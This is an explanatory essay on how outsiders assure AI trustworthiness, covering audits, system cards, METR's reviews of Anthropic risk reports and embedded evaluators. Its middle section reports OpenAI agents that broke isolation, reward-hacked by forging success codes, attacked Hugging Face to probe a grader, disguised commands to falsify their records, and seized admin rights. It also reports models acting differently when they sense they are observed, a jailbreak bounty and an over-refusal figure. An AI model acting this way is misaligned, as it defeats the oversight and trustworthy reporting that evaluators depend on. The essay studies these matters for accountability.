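# How outsiders can be assured that AI systems are trustworthy: voluntary measures, legal requirements and their combination

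## What AI assurance is and how the two routes differ

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system or its developer is. The term comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) treats these as three steps. Measuring means gathering data on how a system behaves and how its developer manages it. Evaluating means comparing that data with a benchmark, a standard or a legal rule. Communicating means sharing the results, in anything from an internal report to a certificate that customers can look up. Without this last step, outsiders learn nothing from the developer's measurements and evaluations.

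The people who depend on communication are external stakeholders, meaning anyone outside the developer who is affected by an AI system or has to make a decision about it. They include users, insurers, investors, regulators and bystanders who never chose to deal with the system. Few of them can do the measuring themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and that interpreting them takes expertise. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, cite a small survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, who appraise companies for a living. While 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

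Evidence can reach these outsiders by two routes. A self-regulatory measure is one that a developer or its industry adopts without being legally required to, such as publishing test results or inviting outside testers in. A regulatory, or mandated, measure is one that the law requires, with a penalty for failing to carry it out.

### Trust, audits and third parties

A trustworthy system is one that deserves trust, but people may trust a system just because it was advertised well. Assurance aims to have people rely on a system about as much as the evidence warrants. That can mean relying on it more, because someone who refuses a sound medical tool out of general suspicion misses out on its benefits.

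The evidence needed depends on what is being trusted. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) note in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that trust in an artifact rests mainly on competence and reliability, whereas trust in people and institutions also rests on motives and integrity. Tests are much better suited to assessing competence and reliability than motives and integrity. For example, a good test can establish that a model refuses certain dangerous requests today, but not that the company will still be paying for the safeguards next year.

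In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines evidence to determine whether claims are true or standards are met. Brundage and colleagues relate audits to three looser terms. Verification confirms or refutes a particular claim, such as how much computing power a developer used in training. Evaluation measures the properties of a system or of the organization that runs it. An assessment is either or both of these, whether rigorous or not, and an audit is an assessment done systematically enough for others to rely on.

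People use the word "audit" for different activities, as the UK government complained in *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021). In a compliance audit, which developed from the checking of financial statements, the auditor examines records and conduct. In a bias audit, which developed from research on discrimination, the auditor submits inputs and examines the outputs. For example, the auditor might submit two equally good résumés to a hiring tool, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name, and compare the scores. A tool could pass that test even if its developer had kept no records, so a buyer who is told that a tool has been audited learns little without knowing which kind of audit took place.

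A third party is a body, other than the developer or its customer, that checks the developer's claims. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses a looser definition. It requires only that assessors be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so an employee from another department could qualify. The difference would matter to an insurer, because the company under examination pays that employee's salary.

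Certification is an independent body's statement that a product, person or organization has met an objective standard. Accreditation confirms that those who test and certify are competent to do so. For example, the United Kingdom's accreditation service accredits laboratories that test for asbestos.

### From ethics principles to verifiable claims

The present debate grew out of disappointment with ethics principles. By 2019 more than 80 organizations had published or adopted principles for AI, according to a study that Avin and colleagues cite. The lists had much in common, including safety, privacy, fairness and accountability. But they were not binding, outsiders had little way to check whether a company followed its own list, and critics began to talk of "ethics washing."

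An April 2019 meeting in San Francisco of researchers from universities, industry laboratories and civil society groups led to a report with 59 authors. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) shifted attention from principles to verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to be false and whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and argument. For example, if a developer promises to follow a data-usage protocol it has published, an inspector with access to the logs can check whether it did, but a promise to act in society's interests is too vague for an inspector to know what to check.

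The 2020 report recommended ten mechanisms for producing such evidence. Four are institutional:

- third-party audits, in which an outside body sees confidential material and reports on whether the developer's claims are accurate;
- red-team exercises, in which specialists attack a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses first;
- bias and safety bounties, which pay outsiders for discovering flaws;
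- the sharing of AI incidents, meaning cases where a system caused or could have caused harm.

Three of the measures concern software. Audit trails are records of how a developer built and ran a system. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces its output. Privacy-preserving machine learning lets developers train models while exposing less personal data. The remaining three concern hardware: security features in AI chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding of computing power for academics so that they can test industry's claims.

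Avin and colleagues' summary in *Science* the following year dropped the hardware group and divided the other seven by whom they serve. Third-party audits, bounties and incident sharing inform outsiders directly, because they give people other than the developer a reason to investigate and a way to share what they find. Red teams, audit trails, interpretability and privacy techniques improve the developer's own practice, and the public learns the results only if someone reports them. An insurer, for example, cannot use an audit trail until an auditor has read it.

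Incident sharing shows why good intentions may not be enough even for the direct mechanisms. When a company reports its own failures, only its own reputation suffers, but its competitors learn from the failures too, so each company would rather the others did the reporting. Avin and colleagues suggested anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party as a stopgap until regulators made reporting compulsory. The 2020 paper that set out the standard list of voluntary mechanisms likewise said that private auditing should complement government regulation, not replace it.

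### Who decides that a check happens, and who carries it out

People arguing about assurance often conflate two questions, although every combination of answers exists. The first is whether the developer chooses to have a check done or the law requires it. The second is whether the developer, a third party or the state does the checking.

| | The developer checks | A private third party checks | A state body checks |
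|---|---|---|---|
| **The developer decides** | System cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's properties and risks | Outside evaluations of frontier models | Pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute |
| **The law decides** | A provider's monitoring of its own high-risk system after sale, under the EU's AI Act | Audits of the accounts of US public companies | Tax audits by Britain's revenue authority |

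(A state agency is strictly speaking a third party too. It has its own column because a state can give its agencies powers that no private firm has.)

The top right cell covers outside checks that developers accept voluntarily. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that have tested models before release with the developers' permission. According to Brundage and colleagues, the tests uncovered safety problems that the developers then fixed. The bottom left cell covers legal duties that providers can meet by checking their own systems. European law lets the providers of many high-risk systems assess their own conformity, but requires others to use an outside notified body.

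The law can require a check and leave the work to private firms, as it does with audits of company accounts. In the United States, a non-profit board that Congress established in 2002 sets the auditing standards and inspects and disciplines the audit firms. Illinois has since applied the same combination of legal requirement and private auditing to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, by requiring outside audits of them.

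Who decides on a check determines which developers face one. A voluntary check reaches only those who volunteer, and Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence its timing, its scope and what the assessor may publish. Who carries out the check determines how much the checker knows and how far the result should be believed. The developer knows the most but has the strongest interest in a favorable result, while third parties tend to be more independent but less informed. Assurance firms told the British government that they could not get enough information about the systems they were assessing. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) attributes this partly to clients' worries about confidentiality. A state body avoids the problem only if the law gives it a right of access, because when it tests by invitation it sees only what the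 developer chooses to show.

### Why careful developers cannot simply say so

A careful developer can't simply advertise its care and charge more, even if that care is valuable. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic explanation, using the example of second-hand cars, where a "lemon" is a bad one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, judged the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

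Invented numbers for AI products can illustrate the argument. A careful product is worth 100 to buyers and costs 85 to make, while a careless one is worth 60 and costs 50. Half the products on sale are of each kind. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so the most a sensible buyer will pay is the average value, 80. At that price the careful seller loses 5 on every sale and leaves the market. Buyers can work out that only careless products remain, so the most they will pay drops to 60. That still covers the careless seller's costs of 50, so the careless seller stays in the market.

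Everyone here acts sensibly, but buyer and seller still lose the gain of 15 they could have shared on each careful product, which is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 85. Now suppose an audit costs 5 and only careful products can pass it. The careful seller's costs rise to 90, which is still below 100, so the product returns to the market and buyer and seller recover 10 of the lost 15. In this example, an audit would pay for itself at any price under 15.

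The outcome also depends on the share *q* of products that are careful. Buyers will pay up to 60 + 40*q*, which covers the 85 a careful seller needs only when *q* is at least 0.625. Without audits, careful sellers can therefore stay in the market if they make up at least five in eight sellers, but not if they make up half, because buyers would then pay only 80.

Disclosure seems cheaper than auditing, but sellers often disclose selectively. In theory, if careful sellers could prove their quality at no cost, they would all do so, and buyers would take silence as a sign of poor quality. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on this "unraveling" and finds that it is often incomplete. Sellers pick the favorable figures, and delay the bad ones or hide them in complex disclosures. AI developers have a further reason to disclose little. Papakonstantinou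 and colleagues argue that a firm that documents its system's limitations shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where it is weak, while a rival that publishes little avoids this exposure.

Erlei and colleagues also tested the buyers' side of the market. They gave 330 people 30 small decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake or whether to approve a loan. Participants could make each decision themselves or leave it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The experimenters expected an unaided person to be right about 55% of the time. Participants who saw only the systems' names chose bad ones roughly as often as if they had picked at random. They learned little over the 30 rounds, although they saw after every decision whether it had been correct.

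A second group saw an accuracy label. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones. When six in ten systems were bad, a high score raised the chance that a system was good from 40% to 67%, which made delegating worthwhile. When nine in ten were bad, it raised the chance from 10% to only 25%. Consistent with this, the label clearly raised earnings when three or six systems in ten were bad, but had no reliable effect when nine were. Surprisingly, 30 people who had full information and could identify a good system with certainty delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. The study can't show careful firms leaving the market, because the experimenters held the price fixed and there were no real sellers. It does suggest that buyers' own experience is a poor substitute for assurance, and that people may underuse even excellent evidence.

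In the lemons model, buyers pay for quality that benefits them. But AI systems can also harm bystanders, who are not party to the sale, so even perfectly informed customers may pay too little for precautions that protect bystanders. Audits that customers demand will likewise tend to cover what customers care about. This is an argument for some legal requirement, however well informed buyers are.

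### When a claim deserves belief

Akerlof expected institutions to grow up around the problem, some private and some governmental. Guarantees shift the risk to the seller. Brand names let a disappointed customer retaliate by buying elsewhere. Licenses keep some of the unqualified out. All of them work by making it expensive to pass off bad goods as good, and one can state the general condition in a line. An outsider has reason to believe a claim when

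*chance that a lie is detected × loss that follows detection > gain from lying.*

In the earlier example, the careless seller gains 40 by passing as careful, because it can charge 100 instead of 60. If outsiders catch one lie in ten, the loss from being caught must exceed 400 to make lying unprofitable on average, but if they catch one in two, the loss need only exceed 80. A check that makes detection more likely can therefore deter lying without a very large penalty.

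The condition multiplies detection by loss, so neither is useful without the other. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues gives an example from arms control. Treaties ban chemical weapons, and the world knew that Bashar al-Assad's government had used them against civilians in Syria, but the consequences were minimal. Avin and colleagues similarly argue that AI audits contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences.

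A developer acting by choice can change every term to some degree. It raises the chance of detection when it opens its records to auditors or pays bounties. It raises its own potential loss when it signs contracts with penalties or stakes a valuable brand on a specific promise. It can reduce the gain from lying by adopting a corporate structure or a binding commitment under which its owners profit less from cutting corners. But much of this remains under the developer's control. Outsiders had no say when Meta disbanded its responsible-AI team or when Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society division, two cases that Papakonstantinou and colleagues recall.

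The law's particular strength is that it can reach developers who would never volunteer. It can require them to keep records, admit inspectors and report incidents, all of which make lies more likely to be detected. It can also add fines or exclusion from the market to whatever customers do on their own. The law has less influence over the gain from lying, which depends largely on how much more developers can earn by being first or seeming safest. It can still take back profits afterward, and by binding competitors equally, it can protect a careful firm from being undercut. Passing a law does not guarantee any of these effects. If it requires developers to publish a document but gives nobody the job of checking it, the chance of detecting a lie may hardly change.

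The condition also assumes that the developer knows the truth, which it often doesn't. Brundage and colleagues cite developers' limited understanding of their own systems as a reason for outside audits, separate from developers' conflicts of interest. Penalties for lying don't correct sincere mistakes, which somebody still has to find. Heavy penalties can even make them harder to find. A risk that a company recorded but didn't fix may hurt it more in court than one it never recorded, so heavier penalties can lead companies to write less down unless the law also requires the records.

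## How voluntary checks by outsiders work today

A developer that volunteers for a check has a say in the terms, so anyone reading the result needs to know who chose what to examine, how much the examiner could see and who decided what to publish. Frontier developers use six main voluntary measures, whose usual terms differ a good deal.

| Measure | Who sets the scope | What access the examiner has | Who controls publication | What an outsider learns |
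|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Full, since the developer tests its own model | The developer | The results the developer chose to include |
| Evaluation by an invited private body | Both sides, by contract | Anything from an unreleased model to internal files and staff | Often the evaluator, after the developer's redactions | An outside judgment, perhaps without all the evidence |
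| Testing by a government institute | Both sides, by agreement | Models before release, sometimes with safeguards off | Both sides | A summary, often after the developer has fixed the problem |
| Testing by a rival developer | The rival picks the tests | Public models, with some safeguards relaxed | The rival | How the model does on tests its maker did not design |
| Bounty for reported flaws | The developer, in the rules | Usually about what a customer has | Usually the developer | Sometimes little more than that the bounty exists |
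| Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 | The company picks the activities to cover | Documents and staff interviews | The company shows the certificate | That its management procedures meet the standard |

System cards supply much of the public evidence about new models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). A precise figure in a card is useful because someone may later show it to be wrong, but readers cannot tell when a developer has run a test and left it out.

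Private evaluators can see more, on terms set by each contract. One of the best known is METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models. It evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release and published its own summary in September 2026, according to its list of recent work. Outsiders rarely get to read evaluators' contracts, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Without seeing the contract, a reader can't tell whether the evaluator looked for a danger that its summary doesn't mention.

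The British and American government institutes test AI models under agreements that developers sign by choice. The American institute reached its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Testers sometimes get a version of a model with the safeguards switched off, which lets them separate what the model can do from what the safeguards prevent. In July 2025 the American institute found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, and the public learned of them in September. Waiting to publish flaws until they are fixed makes sense for security, but it means outsiders cannot tell how many problems remain unpublished.

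Rival AI companies have expertise that many evaluators lack. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI's testers reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own models answered more and made more mistakes. A company's account of its competitor's product needs careful reading, but both companies were publishing at the same time, so each had a reason to be fair.

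Bounties let many more people test a system, under rules the developer writes. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get its GPT-5 model to answer ten biological and chemical questions it was meant to refuse. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts and findings. An unclaimed prize is hard to interpret, because the safeguards may be strong or the most skilled people may have had better-paid work.

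ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, concerns the organization more than the model. It sets requirements for how a company assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and corrects its mistakes. A certification body examines the paperwork and interviews staff, then returns for yearly checks while the certificate is valid, which is three years. A business customer can learn from the certificate that somebody at the company is responsible for AI risk and follows a procedure, but not whether a particular model will help someone make a weapon.

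### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. Some concern sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the first sabotage report, which was on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed.

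Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, along with other materials. By comparing the drafts, METR could see exactly what would be withheld from the public and judge whether the redactions made the public version misleading. But METR was reviewing an argument that Anthropic had written, based largely on evidence that Anthropic had gathered. A reviewer in that position can find a weak step in the argument, but is less likely to find a danger that nobody at the company thought to examine. Finding such a danger would take an assessment done independently from the start.

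The next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had two versions, and METR reviewed both. Anthropic again gave METR an unredacted text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) finds that the March 3 version generally represents the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. METR published this review alongside its review of the February 11 version, with an appendix on the differences. It expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the March text, though perhaps not word for word, and said it would publish another review if any changes affected its opinions.

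In May METR turned to a different risk. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on whether Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, might cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) published its original review of that section, an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report, and an appendix on how the two reviews differ.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

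In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

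The two sides agreed on seven questions on July 29, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

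The investigation was planned for two days. During the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, the records of what individual agents did and "thought." OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they revealed little about agents that stayed out of the attack. METR noted in a draft that its data might be incomplete. OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, this time chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check this larger set, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check allowed METR to test whether the data was complete without relying on OpenAI's word.

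The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be hacked in the intended way, and many of these agents had been given one of those impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to cheat by generating the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks their main aim was to learn how that grader worked. OpenAI hadn't used such a grader, so the agents could have just submitted the codes.

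Some agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, METR found commands that an agent had disguised as other commands, always in small tests. This raises doubts about the transcripts, which the investigation relies on. The copy of the message board is also open to doubt, because OpenAI made it on July 20, and by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights over a system that ran the software store. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

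The amount of text was another limitation. There were over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and nobody could have read them all in six days. METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The model made mistakes that METR took some time to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

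OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. METR states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR adjusted some of the emphasis and tone in response.

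METR says its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in after future incidents. It acknowledges that these concerns affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims. Any evaluator that needs a company's invitation faces the same pressure, even if it charges nothing.

The agreed questions also left out much of what an outsider would want to know. The day before the agreement, METR had published an outline of a full investigation. According to The Decoder, such an investigation would include tracing the misbehavior to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. The agreed scope at OpenAI included neither of these. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness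 of OpenAI's safeguards and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The public got a credible account of what the agents did during one week in July, but little evidence about whether OpenAI could prevent a repeat.

### How practice compares with what auditing would need

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues compared outside checks of frontier developers with what they thought proper auditing would require. They gave the best current practice the lowest of their four proposed grades of assurance. Events in the following months are relevant to most of their criticisms.

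The basic complaint about outside assessments was that most relied on public information and on products anyone could use. METR had much greater access in its work at Anthropic and OpenAI, but only because each company agreed to it.

They observed that published results seldom include the exact conditions of a test or show whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. System cards and risk reports hundreds of pages long can describe more of the conditions, but they can't settle whether bad results were softened or withheld as long as the developer decides what to include. METR's redaction statements are a modest improvement because readers can learn from them whether something important is missing.

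Brundage and colleagues also wanted assessments to cover the whole organization, including models that a company uses only internally. In the Hugging Face case, about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Neither a check limited to public products nor a system card for a new product would have covered that model.

In their account, rigor includes letting auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. METR could do this to some extent at OpenAI, where it designed its own analysis, but less so when it reviewed Anthropic's arguments. Standards for how companies and assessors should work together were only beginning to appear. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were none for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should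 report.

Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warned that changes to a system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They called for continuous monitoring, with fresh reviews after major changes. METR made a small commitment of this kind when it promised to look again at the Opus 4.6 report if Anthropic changed it materially, but that is much less than monitoring the system itself.

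The remaining problems are scale and independence. Brundage and colleagues thought the supply of qualified auditors would have to grow rapidly, and an investigation in which three people examined an attack by 700 agents suggests why. To protect independence, they recommended that auditors disclose their financial ties, that companies be unable to shop around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait for a period before moving between auditors and AI companies. METR's refusal of payment addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs companies to invite it back.

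### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a much closer arrangement, in which each frontier company would admit a permanent team of outside evaluators with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He argued this because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its own successors, and because he feared that a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Admitting the evaluators was his first step, since someone would need to confirm that a slowdown was real.

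These embedded evaluators would check whether the company was keeping to its safety practices and commitments, and would report incidents. They would also help assess both the finished products and how the company trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this at once and asked governments to require it of the other companies.

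Under the terms Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the evaluators would see about as much as Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavorable.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, thought the plan naive. He expected evaluators with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks to become part of the company and find it hard to criticize people who were almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Chiodo also insisted that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are about as useful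 as none. It is hard to combine this access with independence, because the conversations that help evaluators understand a company also lead to friendships. Waiting periods between jobs would help with evaluators who hope to be hired, but not with those who have come to like their colleagues.

Both critics also objected to the redactions. Chiodo argued that a company that reserves the right to withhold things in its first proposal has already failed on safety. Edwards expected decisions about redaction to be political and commercial, whatever technical reasons a company gave. The ban on hiding unfavorable findings is a real concession, but "proprietary" is a broad word, and much of the evidence about a company's fastest-moving research is both unfavorable and commercially sensitive.

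Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, criticized the comparison with banks because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants.

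An evaluator who works at the company's offices, on its equipment, could also easily look like an employee to the model, and that could change the model's answers. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the user. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that newer models no longer do. Chiodo proposed sampling a model's behavior when it doesn't detect an observer. Steinhardt replied that random samples of past use don't let anyone anticipate new problems.

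Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, is its fullest reply to the critics. It lists independence among the requirements for evaluators, who should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. It defends confidentiality because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to make up for this confidentiality by seeing the evidence and publishing reasoned conclusions. This reasonably explains why outsiders need a go-between, but it doesn't answer Edwards, because the company still decides what counts as sensitive.

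Anthropic had already announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on September 18, and each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. In the October update, Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, had also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

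The first substantial test of the redaction terms came on November 5, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

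Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas the September terms allowed redactions in only three categories. It said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But it cautioned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on points where another expert might have disagreed.

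However, METR published an unwelcome finding on the same day. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had also read the private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. In private, its central estimate was a factor just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The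 public statement was not false, but outsiders would not have known how close the estimate was to two without someone who had read both versions.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation on five principles, one of which was embedded evaluators. A law could bar a company from removing its evaluators, which would answer Gyges's objection about authority. It would not stop evaluators from growing fond of the people they work with, and its drafters would still have to decide who rules on redactions.

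## Why developers accept voluntary checks, and how well they keep their promises

No law required Anthropic to give METR's staff access to its internal tools, or OpenAI to let investigators in after the Hugging Face break-in. Supporters of voluntary measures think such arrangements can do much of a regulator's work, and some of it better.

One of their best arguments is that few people have the expertise to check frontier AI systems, and the government often can't match what companies pay them. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which investigated the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, observed that self-policing is typical of technically complex industries for these reasons.

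Voluntary rules can also change quickly. Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for handling catastrophic risks, in September 2023, when language models did little more than chat. A law written then would probably have been designed for chatbots. Models can now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks alone, and by July 2026 Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4.

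Voluntary commitments are easier to apply across borders than laws, and they let companies try out a practice before lawmakers require it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) add, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, that companies under no legal compulsion can pursue goals other than minimizing their legal risk. Anthropic (2026) cited its own record as an example when it announced the third version of its policy. It said the policy had led it to build classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require published plans. Anthropic has an interest in overstating its influence, but the order of events is consistent with its account.

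### What developers gain

Reputation is the most obvious incentive, and companies in the same industry often share one. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that only Americans living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Favorable opinion of the whole industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990 (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). A careful company could do little about this alone, so the large producers had a reason to make the others improve.

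The threat of regulation is another reason developers accept voluntary checks. In a chapter for the US National Academies, Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe. An industry that regulates itself may avoid a law, or at least influence what the law requires. The AI companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 said they would follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

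Whether this benefits the public depends on what the voluntary rules replace. For years the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, resisted a federal rule requiring offshore drillers to run complete safety-management systems, and favored recommended practices instead. The oil spill commission noted that the United States adopted the rule only after the 2010 blowout, almost two decades after Britain took a similar approach.

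Customers and insurers can give developers a more direct financial motive to accept checks. A business can refuse to buy from a developer without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and an insurer can charge careful companies less. But a large customer may want fewer restrictions. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, gave up the contract rather than agree.

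### What the White House and Seoul commitments produced

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight commitments to the White House on matters such as adversarial testing, security, watermarking and public reporting. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had satisfied each one. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and item. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

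The average company satisfied 53% of the items. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. The commitment with the highest average, 92%, was on watermarking and tracing AI-generated content. Many companies scored well on it only because their models didn't generate audio or images, but the eight whose models did still averaged 84%.

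Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and let anyone who steals them run it. Companies averaged 17%, and 11 scored zero. (The results section gives an average of 22.9%, but the company scores described there are consistent with 17%.) Companies averaged 34% on bounties and other ways for outsiders to report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

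A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and publishing security details can help thieves. Still, at least one company earned the point for each security item, so others could probably have disclosed more. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta's work with child-safety organizations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

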